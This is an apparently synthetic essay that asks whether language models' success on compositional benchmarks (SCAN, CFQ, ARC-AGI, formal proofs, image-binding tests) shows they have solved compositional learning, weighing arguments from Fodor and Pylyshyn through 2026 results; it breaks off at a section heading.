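# Does fluent performance on compositional tasks show that language models have solved compositional learning?

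## What compositional learning is and how it came to be tested

Compositional learning means learning parts, and rules for combining them, from a limited set of examples and then applying both to new combinations. *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) gives the example of a learner who has met "red" and "car" separately and should then be able to handle a red car without further lessons. Arithmetic, computer programs and most of human language work this way. For decades, critics of neural networks (programs built from many simple numerical units, whose connection strengths training adjusts) argued that such networks could not learn like this. The language models of 2026 are neural networks, and they write long programs and prove theorems. Whether they have thereby solved compositional learning depends on what the original problem was.

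Compositionality is the claim that, in a language, the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) states the principle in roughly these terms. "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse" differ in meaning because the same words are combined differently. Systematicity is a property of whoever understands the language, in that anyone who understands one of these sentences also understands the other. Productivity is the open-endedness of this ability, which extends to "The cook heard that the nurse thanked the driver" and to sentences with still more clauses. In machine learning, productivity is tested as length generalisation, which means solving longer instances of a task than any met in training. Idioms are the standard exception, since knowing "kick" and "bucket"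 is not much help in understanding "kick the bucket".

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made the case against neural networks that critics still cite. They objected to modelling the mind as a network of units that pass activation to one another. Instead, they defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols that have parts, much as a conventional computer program does.

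Fodor and Pylyshyn start by observing that human abilities come in clusters. You don't find English speakers who can say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John, whereas someone who has memorised a phrase book could know any one page and not the next. If thoughts have reusable parts, you would expect these clusters, because the two thoughts about John and the girl share their constituents and the way they are combined. In the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, each thought has its own node, and nothing in the architecture ties the two together. An engineer can wire up one node just as easily as both, or build a network that infers P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that if a connectionist replies that real brains happen to contain both nodes, this merely stipulates what needed explaining, and that the connectionist still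 needs a mechanism that ensures it.

Suppose that someone supplies the mechanism, so that a network does have representations with parts and operations that respond to those parts. The argument continues that the network then implements a Classical system. A VAX, a minicomputer of the period, also consists of elements that excite one another across thresholds, yet it is an ordinary symbol-processing machine at the level where it handles representations. Describing the network would show how the symbol system is built, but would not offer a rival to it. *Systematicity redux*, a later paper on the challenge, puts the two halves of the argument together as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity, and is inadequate, or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and is not an alternative to the Classical view.

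Fodor and Pylyshyn conceded that networks can realize virtually any mapping from inputs to outputs, so a network that passed every test would not refute them; they would ask what made it pass. The second half of their argument matters little to an engineer, who wants a system that composes reliably and has no reason to mind if it turns out to contain a symbol system. The premise most open to challenge is that a network's representations have no internal parts. This is true of the hand-labelled nodes in the 1988 examples, but finding out whether it is true of a network that has learned its own representations from data requires examining those representations.

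### The learning problem stated exactly

The 1988 argument is mostly about finished minds. The learning problem asks how a learner gets from a limited sample of combinations to the right answers on the rest. In the simplest case there is a set of verbs and a set of modifiers, and the correct answer for a verb $v$ with a modifier $m$ is

$$f(v, m) = C(g(v), h(m))$$

where $g(v)$ is what the verb contributes, $h(m)$ is what the modifier contributes and $C$ is the combining rule. The learner sees correct answers for some of the pairs and then faces the others. For longer expressions the rule applies to its own outputs, and the test can include phrases with more layers than any in the training sample.

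Suppose there are 20 verbs and 30 modifiers, hence 600 pairs, and the answer is the number of seconds that a robot needs to carry out the command. A learner that memorises needs all 600. But say each verb takes a fixed time and each modifier adds a fixed time. Train on every verb with "slowly" (20 pairs) and on "walk" with each of the other 29 modifiers, which makes 49 pairs. If "jump slowly" takes 9 seconds, "walk backwards" 7 and "walk slowly" 5, then "jump backwards" must take 9 + 7 − 5 = 11. The same sum yields all 551 missing answers. (There are 50 unknown effects, but one can shift a constant from the verbs to the modifiers without changing any total, so 49 pairs are enough.)

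The training pairs have to be well chosen. If the verbs are split into two groups of ten and the modifiers into two groups of fifteen, training could cover every pairing of the first verb group with the first modifier group, and of the second with the second. That is 300 pairs, six times as many as before, but the other 300 pairs remain undetermined. Training on one of those as well would determine the rest.

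More importantly, the learner also has to assume that the effects are separable. The 49 pairs don't show that times add up, because a table with those 49 answers and random numbers everywhere else fits the training data equally well. So the assumption must come from the learner's design, the way training works, or earlier experience with similar tasks. Fodor and Pylyshyn's Classical architecture has something like this assumption built in, and the empirical question about neural networks is whether training gives them enough of it. But a learner that always makes the assumption will get every idiom wrong.

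Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, turned this picture into a measurement. They call the individual rules that generate an example its atoms and the combinations of those rules its compounds. A good test, on their account, keeps the atoms about as frequent in the test set as in the training set and makes the compounds as different as possible. They measure the overlap between the two sets by

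$$\sum_k p_k^{\alpha} q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency of item $k$ in training and $q_k$ its frequency in the test. Divergence is one minus the overlap. For atoms they set α to 0.5, which penalises any mismatch in frequency. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because what counts there is whether the learner has met the compound at all. With α at 0.1, a compound ten times rarer in training than in the test still contributes 79% of its test frequency to the overlap, against 32% with α at 0.5, and a compound absent from training contributes nothing. A random split of their data has a compound divergence of zero, while their hardest splits reach about 0.7 with an atom divergence of only 0.02.

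A test can also be unfair because the training sample does not settle the answer, even for a learner with sensible assumptions. A low score on such a test is not evidence about the learner. Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, found a case in ReaSCAN, a benchmark of navigation commands in a grid world. Their best model scored 27.3% on a test set meant to measure deeper nesting. To succeed, a model had to treat "and" differently from "that is", but the two did the same job in the training commands. After they changed the training data, simple models did generalise to deeper commands.

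### SCAN and the tests that followed

The best-known test of this kind is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) to check the old argument against the neural networks of their day. SCAN has 13 words, 6 actions and 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent network, a design that reads a command word by word and carries a running summary forward. Each network started from random settings and learned only from SCAN. Lake and Baroni varied which commands they held back from training.

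| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | all that need up to 22 actions | those that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" on its own, other actions in all combinations | "turn left" in combinations | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" on its own, other actions in all combinations | "jump" in combinations | 1.2% |

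On the random split, networks did well with little training data. The architecture that was best overall got about 93% of new commands right after seeing only 4% of the distinct commands. The tests in the last two rows both require the same inference, from a word met in isolation to its use with "twice", "around" and the rest, but the training data differ. The action LTURN appears throughout the training data, for instance as part of the answer to "walk left", whereas JUMP appears only as the answer to the one-word command, so the networks had never seen it as part of a longer answer.

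A learner who knows that "x twice" means doing x two times, whatever x is, can follow "jump twice" after learning only what "jump" means. Lake and Baroni allowed that the pure version of the test might give the network too little to go on, since nothing in the training data showed that jumping is an action like walking. So they added some composed "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones was 38.3% with 8 added commands and 88.4% with 32. The ability grew gradually with examples, whereas a learner who had only been missing the hint that "jump" is a verb like the others would presumably have got nearly everything right after the first few.

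Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) criticised SCAN early on in *Jump to better conclusions*. They argued that it did not always capture the generalisation it was designed for, and showed that models that do well on it do not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. SCAN's language is also very small.

Two larger benchmarks came closer to English. In *COGS* (2020), Kim and Linzen trained small networks to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Accuracy fell from 96–99% on ordinary test sentences to 16–35% on sentences with, for example, "hedgehog" as an object when it had appeared only as a subject in training. For CFQ, Keysers and colleagues generated about 239,000 questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, with matching database queries. The accuracy of three network designs dropped as compound divergence rose. Some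 of the COGS gap may come more from the answer format than from difficulty with meaning, as *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies incidental details of the formulas that strongly affect scores. Later Transformer models did far better on these datasets, and the case that compositional learning is solved starts from those results.

### From small networks to language models

Nearly all current language models use a network design called the Transformer. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, explains its central mechanism, self-attention. When the model processes a token (a word or piece of a word), it assigns a weight to each earlier token and mixes in information from them according to those weights. This lets the model use information about a subject when it processes the verb, even if the subject is far back in the text. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of learning,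 the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, to reduce the error.

In-context learning happens later, when the model picks up a task from instructions or a few worked examples in the prompt, with its parameters unchanged. In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model makes many attempts at a task, a checker or a second model scores them, and training changes the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The attempts often include a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that the model writes before its answer.

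The main consequence for the learning problem is that the tester no longer controls the training sample. Lake and Baroni knew every command their networks had been trained on. A language model is trained on a large part of the written internet and often on tasks that its developer has not published. Millière notes that this makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned the principles behind a construction or memorised a large number of constructions.

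### Performance, competence and three readings of "solved"

Linguists distinguish performance, what a speaker does on given occasions, from competence, the underlying ability that explains it. A speaker can perform badly despite having the competence, or perform well without it. The connectionists Rumelhart and McClelland took the difficulty of sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved" as evidence that people's capacity for nesting is limited. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such sentences overload memory, and that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which give them more resources without changing their knowledge of the language.

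Researchers can give a network an aid comparable to pencil and paper. On the length split, Lake and Baroni stopped the networks from ending their answers too early, and the best model's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Part of the failure was therefore a matter of performance. Accuracy still fell from about 96% on commands that need 24 actions to about 23% on those that need 48, so this aid did not remove the problem.

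Comparisons with people need the same care. Millière discusses a study of nested sentences in which the human subjects received training and feedback but the language models received neither. When Lampinen added a few example sentences to the prompt, the Transformer model Chinchilla did better than the humans even in the hardest conditions. Millière adds that high accuracy establishes competence only if the test rules out shallow shortcuts.

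"Solved" can therefore mean at least three things: that a system performs reliably on the tasks people care about, by whatever means; that it generalises from limited data to combinations the data did not cover; or that it has learned the rule itself, rather than a substitute that gives the same answers on the tests.

Whether the network design that did best overall on SCAN solved the task depends on the reading. On the reliability reading, it did if users' commands resemble the random split, where it got 99.7% right. On the generalisation reading, the answer depends on the word. After training on "turn left" in isolation, it handled 90.0% of the combinations, but after training on "jump" in isolation, it handled 0.08%. On the rule reading, it did not solve the task, even for "turn left". In a typical run, it got "jump right and turn left twice" right but "jump right and turn left" wrong.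 Memory limits can't explain the error, because the command it failed is shorter. It is also possible to know a rule but apply it unreliably, as a tired clerk does who knows how to add but makes a slip in every tenth column of figures.

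## The case that frontier models have solved the problem

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander won a three-year bet that image generators would learn to follow prompts with several interlocking parts. His opponent had thought this would take a system with an internal model of the world. In Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander drew a general lesson. Models move from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and when the patterns are as deep as those that humans can match, people call it understanding. Every time someone had named a task that AI could never do without "real understanding", he wrote, better pattern-matching had done it. (He made an exception for a kind of mental agency at which people are still much better, but he took even that difference to be one of degree.)

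With the results of 2026 added, the argument for compositional learning runs like this:

1. Critics put forward certain tests as tasks that a system could not do without compositional ability.
2. Models now pass those tests and do much harder compositional tasks as well.
3. There are too many possible programs, proofs and scenes for a model to have memorised the right answers.
4. Therefore models have learned to compose.

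The first premise is historically fair. As *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts, Lake and Baroni held that SCAN's harder splits require a compositional understanding of the task, and they concluded from the failures that recurrent networks were still not systematic. Anyone who cited those failures against neural networks needs to explain why later successes don't count in their favour. But failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. A learner that composes will pass a fair version of SCAN, so a failure is strong evidence that a learner doesn't compose, whereas a pass is informative only if nothing else could easily produce it. Fodor and Pylyshyn never accepted passing such a test as proof. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about memorisation.

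Simple arithmetic supports that claim. Suppose an image model knows 1,000 kinds of object, 10 colours and 10 relations such as "on" and "behind". There are then (1,000 × 10)³ × 10², or 100 trillion, possible scenes with three coloured objects and two relations, far more than any collection of captioned pictures contains. A model that gets most of them right can't be looking them up. It could still be adjusting near matches from its training data, and how well that would work depends on coverage, the share of possible combinations (or close relatives of them) that the data contains.

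### Language: how prompted models overcame SCAN and CFQ

In 2019, Keysers and colleagues tested two early Transformers on the length split of SCAN, and both scored 0%, against about 14% for a recurrent network. Specialised methods then solved some of the splits. *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis* (2020) reports that a network trained on related problems reached 99.95% on the "jump" split but only 16.64% on the length split. The paper also introduces a method in which a network writes a set of rules that accounts for the examples, and this method found a grammar that solves SCAN. But designing a system to output rules builds in the assumption that there are rules to find.

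The result that changed the discussion came from a general language model with no extra training. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced a method with two kinds of prompt. One contains 8 examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones, and the other contains 14 examples of how to turn commands into actions. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022) illustrates the method with the command "look around right thrice and walk twice". The model first splits it into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". It then translates "look right", and the program running the test adds the answer to the prompt before asking for "look around right", continuing this way up to the full command. The full command needs 26 actions, so it would fall in the test set of Lake and Baroni's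 length split.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, got 16.7% of a compositional split of SCAN right with a standard prompt. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting left it at about 16%, so writing out intermediate steps was not enough by itself. The model got 99.7% right with a new method, in which it solved the parts of a problem in order of size and reused the answers.

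Some of this success may be due to the prompts rather than the model. SCAN's grammar has only about 20 rules, and 8 well-chosen decompositions reveal much of it. The prompts also used the notation of the programming language Python, in which a repeated action can be written as a multiplication, so the model did not have to write out 48 actions one by one. The baseline prompts used the same notation and still failed, so the notation can't be the whole explanation. Still, GPT-3 succeeded with 22 examples, whereas the 2017 networks failed after training on thousands of commands. The comparison favors GPT-3, though, because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including some computer code.

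*From Frege to chatGPT* also relays the objection that an ability so dependent on the prompt is fragile and can't be a genuine competence. Defenders can answer with Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about pencil and paper. This reply is only partly convincing, because the decomposition examples give the model a method as well as space to work. It has since become stronger, because models trained with reinforcement learning on written reasoning routinely break problems into steps without being shown how.

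CFQ was harder to solve this way because its questions are more varied than SCAN's commands, and a few examples can't cover all the ways to break them down. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* therefore had the model analyse each question's syntax, used the analysis to pick relevant examples from a pool, and had the model build the database query piece by piece. This method set a new best result on CFQ with about 1% of the training data used by earlier approaches.

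Both benchmarks would be easy for a model that can program, because twenty rules fit into a short script and current models write far longer ones. ARC-AGI-2 is a better test of current models. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Many of the puzzles combine several rules. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* that, as he understood it, scores on ARC-AGI-2 were still poor, including in a part that focuses on compositionality. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed that model at 95.0% and four others between 89.2% and 92.5%. Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out what to do. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

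These puzzles are stronger evidence than SCAN, because the model isn't given the decomposition and has to infer the rule from a few examples in the test item. But the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI ran Astra through its own interface with two settings changed. OpenAI describes the changes as general and not targeted at the benchmark. Such settings are part of the scaffold, the program around a model, and they make it difficult to attribute the whole jump from 7.8% to the model itself.

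### Why programs and proofs are demanding compositional objects

Programs and formal proofs are purer cases of composition than English because they have no idioms. A program's behavior depends entirely on its instructions and how they fit together. For example, a function in one file may use two numbers returned by a function in another. If it reads them in the wrong order, the program may fail even though neither function looks wrong on its own.

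Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, makes the structure explicit. A theorem in Lean works like a function that takes proofs as inputs and returns a proof. For example, one basic theorem takes a proof that *a* ≤ *b* and a proof that *b* ≤ *c*, and returns a proof that *a* ≤ *c*. Lean rejects the combination if *b* is not the same in both inputs. If Lean accepts it, the result can be an input to the next theorem. Lean determines what a whole proof establishes from what its parts establish and how they are joined, as the combining rule *C* does for verbs and modifiers. Large projects often start from a blueprint. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one for the prime number theorem that maps every formal statement in the proof and shows which statements depend on which.

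Long proofs also leave very little room for error. Someone who gets each line right 99.99% of the time and never corrects anything would finish a proof of 76,000 lines without a mistake about once in 2,000 attempts. But Lean reports errors, so a model can try again. A finished proof therefore shows that the model and the checker together can reach a correct composition of that size, but not how many wrong ones the model tried first.

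In August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that this took 11 days and that Claude worked largely autonomously. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard had begun a multi-year effort to do the same in 2024. According to *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and contains no placeholders for missing steps. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof already contained the main ideas, so the result is better evidence that Claude can assemble a very large proof correctly than that it can find a new one.

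### Evidence from new mathematics

If a problem was open when a model was trained, its solution was not in the training data. A model's solution to such a problem is therefore the best evidence that models do more than recall.

The benchmark FrontierMath comes close to this, with problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned and mostly kept private. On Tier 4, its hardest part, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in the tier, but the results show no sign that this helped the model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those OpenAI had never seen, though the samples are small. According to OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on a revised version of the tier, and two Claude models scored 87.8%. Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6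 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

By then models were also solving problems that no human had solved. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had proposed that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains how the model found a better one with tools from algebraic number theory, which number theorists had used for decades but hardly anyone had thought to apply to this problem. The obvious way to generalise the grid is to take ever larger pieces of one richer number system, but this gives Erdős's bound again. The model instead kept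 the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. The mathematician Will Sawin puts the gain at about 1% more pairs per doubling of the number of points, which was enough to refute the conjecture.

This is an unusually clear case of composition, because the parts were familiar, their combination was new, and they came from fields far enough apart that a near match in the training data seems unlikely. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), relay the mathematician Terence Tao's point that AI-found solutions lie on a spectrum, from reproducing an answer already in the literature to recombining known techniques in a way that counts as legitimate research. Recombination can look like a lesser achievement to someone assessing originality, but it is the ability that the question of compositional learning is about.

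Larger results followed within months. On 1 August OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems with Lean certificates. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten took about $2,000 of computation at its usual prices. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how long a wave can stay sharply focused. RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* dates the proof to 18 October and its Lean version to the next day. Mathematicians had previously settled only the two-dimensional case, but the new proof holds in every dimension and also settles the Kakeya conjecture. OpenAI released it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption about how hard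 certain computing problems are.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the result a day later.

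Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes how reviewers compiled all 175,187 files, matched the statement to the original hypothesis, ruled out hidden assumptions and ran several independently written checkers. The first version of the proof had about 17 million lines. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter.

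That proof was a collaboration. Alpöge chose the approach, which adapts a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler setting. Stepanov's argument relies on a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, by Alpöge's account, "far outpaced" him near the end. It would be wrong to say that Claude composed the proof alone from a one-line request, and at least as wrong to credit Alpöge with the composition, since he says he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out.

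These announcements omit the number of problems attempted. Tao has complained that laboratories announce successes and not failures, and the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the company had tried other major problems in the August effort without success. To measure a success rate, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance and gave five AI systems $300 worth of computation on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Bloom had picked the problems for interest and difficulty, and human mathematicians had failed to solve any of them, so the score doesn't show that the models can't compose. It does mean that a model's best proofs are a poor guide to how it will do on the next problem.

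Results on software support the same conclusion, though less dramatically. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra recovered the logic of a compiled program without seeing its source code in 88.0% of cases on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. It scores lower on harder suites of programming tasks, with 53.3% on the main part of FrontierCode, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 74.1% on DeepSWE. Progress is also uneven across domains. Epoch AI's Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra holds the record on the organisation's mathematics index but is still behind Claude Fable 5.1 on its software index.

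One comparison in OpenAI's table slightly weakens the argument. Astra turned every known software flaw in a test called ExploitBench into a working attack. OpenAI was concerned that such flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, so it assembled a second set from the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% on the first set to 5.5% on the second. Recent flaws may be harder to exploit, and a score of 39.0% on new material is hard to explain by memorisation. But a high score on an older test isn't, on its own, a reliable measure of skill with new combinations.

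### Images: binding, relations, counting and negation

Composition errors are easy to see in pictures. The central difficulty is binding, or keeping track of which property belongs to which object. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words, so a system that only registers which words are present cannot tell them apart. Relations also require keeping track of which object has which role, since an astronaut riding a horse is a different scene from a horse riding an astronaut. When a prompt specifies a number of objects, the picture must contain exactly that many. A prompt with negation mentions something in order to exclude it, so a generator that draws whatever the text mentions will put wheels on "a bicycle with no wheels".

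Alexander's bet began with failures of this sort. In 2022 he asked OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to draw a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. He wrote in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the images had most of the shapes and colours, but the system could not capture how the words related to one another. When he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick tended to appear on the astronaut, presumably because that is the more plausible picture.

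The bet used five prompts of this kind. One described a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. A model would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was right in every detail. He claimed victory after three months with images from Google's Imagen. Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his professional evaluators check the images, and they disagreed with Alexander's claim.

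| Date | Model | Prompts passed, of five | Who judged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 (Alexander had counted 3) | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; the agreed judge, Gwern, confirmed the win |

The bet's terms were lenient, because a generator that gets a scene right only one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and would have won about three times in four. DALL-E 3, which was near the threshold, performed unevenly in the 2024 round. Surge AI found that nine of its ten images satisfied the prompt about a cat in a top hat, but the model failed on prompts that asked for keys in mouths and bells on tails. GPT-4o did much better than the terms required, getting all five prompts right on the first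 try. A model with a success rate below 55% on such prompts would do that less than about 5% of the time.

Benchmarks, which use more prompts, show the same improvement. *TIFA* (2023) found that the best image generators handled common objects, animals and colours well but had trouble with several objects at once, spatial relations and who was doing what. According to *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026), GenEval, also from 2023, tests single objects, pairs of objects, counting, colours, positions and matching colours to the right objects. An object-detection program checks whether the picture contains what the prompt describes. Top scores rose from 0.61 to about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026).

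Scoring errors account for some of the remaining 0.10. *EPIC* (2026), which describes a method for steering image generators, reports 90.0% on GenEval. It also used GPT-5.5 to recheck images that GenEval had failed, and GPT-5.5 judged some of them correct in each category examined, including counting and position. The paper attributes this to drift, meaning that GenEval's detection program is no longer well matched to newer images. Researchers have moved to harder suites for this reason. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) uses GenEval 2, whose 800 prompts are meant to address both saturation and drift. According to *Infinity and Beyond* (2025), T2I-CompBench++ covers eight aspects of composition, including the binding of colours, shapes and textures, and spatial relations in three dimensions.

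Individual pictures have become impressive too. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted one that ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made for a user who wanted to stack several well-known tests. A pelican rides a bicycle with a police car behind it, an astronaut rides the pelican and a horse rides the astronaut. Reversed roles of this kind were a standard way to trip up image models in 2022. (The model also added a road sign that reads "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS", which the prompt had not asked for.)

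#### Which errors remain

Hu and colleagues built GenOlympiad to find out where the best image generators still fail. It has 801 prompts with constraints a viewer can check by eye, such as a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun, or 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. Their strict score counts a picture only if it meets every hard constraint. The best dedicated image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9 out of 100.

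They also tried two workarounds. In one, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt before OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 drew the picture. In the other, GPT-6 Astra wrote a program that draws the picture. The strict scores for some of the nine kinds of task were:

| Kind of task | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
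| Exact quantities and measurements | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Outcomes the prompt leaves to be worked out | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Space and perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| Scenes that contradict common sense | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Consistency between distant parts | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| All nine kinds | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

The jump from 6.5 to 55.8 is the most informative result. Once a language model has worked out that sixteen sixes and seven fives make 131 and put this in the prompt, GPT-Image-2.5 can often draw the result, so much of the apparent drawing failure came from not doing the calculation first. Rewriting the prompt did not help with space and perspective, where the problem seems to be in the drawing itself. Generating the image with code that places every object by explicit coordinates more than doubles the best generator's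 score on quantities, though the pictures are less attractive.

This fits a guess that Alexander made in 2025. GPT-4o had failed on a harder prompt of his, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key in its mouth. He compared the model to a person trying to hold a prompt in working memory after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when systems could plan a picture and check it part by part. The rewriting result supports the part about planning, but even GPT-6 Astra with code fails about 60% of the tasks.

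That figure is not a failure rate on ordinary requests, because Hu and colleagues chose the hardest prompts they could find. Some of those prompts test knowledge (such as flags or the current air quality) as much as composition. The researchers also leave out pictures that their grading system can't analyse, so different models are scored on slightly different tasks. Even so, the trend is upward, with OpenAI's generators going from 5.2 to 14.9 over four releases.

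Models also make mistakes on the reverse task, judging whether a picture matches a description. CLIPScore, an early automatic measure, reduces the match to one similarity number, which Hu and colleagues note does not correlate strongly with human judgement. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, do better, and the one Hu and colleagues used agreed with people 94.7% of the time on easy questions. But it often gets questions like "are there eight blue caps?" wrong, so they have it draw a box around each cap and confirm the boxes one at a time, and then an ordinary program counts them. The model reliably recognises the parts but does not decide how to combine them.

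### Which premise opponents deny

Marcus grants that Alexander won the bet and that GPT-4o is much better than DALL-E 2, but he denies that success on some prompts shows a general ability. He also rejects the version of the premise about memorisation that the bet needed. The space of scenes may be vast, but the five prompts had been public for three years, and a company can train on made-up variations of any known problem. Within minutes he found new prompts that GPT-4o failed. One was for five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. In the first of four failed attempts, the person had two arms, the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

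The 2026 image results fit his prediction fairly well, since the GenOlympiad prompts are a collection of the kind of counterexamples he described. His explanation is weaker outside images. Nobody could have trained a model on variations of the answer to the unit-distance problem, because no answer was known. Anyone who rejects the argument there must instead deny either that a handful of announced successes represents what the models can generally do, or that a correct proof shows how the model arrived at it.

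The evidence supports the three readings of "solved" to different degrees. Reliable performance on tasks that people care about is well supported for ordinary image prompts and for much of mathematics and programming where a checker can catch mistakes, but it is not supported for exact counts or spatial layouts in pictures. The generalisation reading requires that models handle combinations they have not met and that they learned to do so from limited data. The proofs of open problems and the ARC-AGI-2 scores are good evidence for the first requirement, but they are poor evidence for the second because the models were trained on much of the written internet.

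None of the results is direct evidence of whether the models possess the rule itself. A model that writes a correct 20-rule interpreter for SCAN has stated the rule explicitly, but the interpreter doesn't show what in the network produced it.

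## The case that test success leaves the question open

A test covers only some of the combinations that a task allows, but a claim to have solved compositional learning is also about the rest. Many different functions pass any finite test, and they give different answers on inputs outside it. Training rewards a network for passing whether or not it has learned the task's rule, so a pass doesn't identify what the network has learned. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several explanations equally well.

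Researchers who are impressed by modern networks accept at least the first step of this argument. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give the example of a learner who hears that "1,2 -> 3" is a valid string and has to guess another. A learner who counts along the number line might guess "3,4 -> 5", while one who stays close to the characters in the example might guess "3,4 -> 3". (A learner who thought of addition would guess "3,4 -> 7".) A single example can't rule out any of these guesses.

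### A multiplication procedure and a substitute

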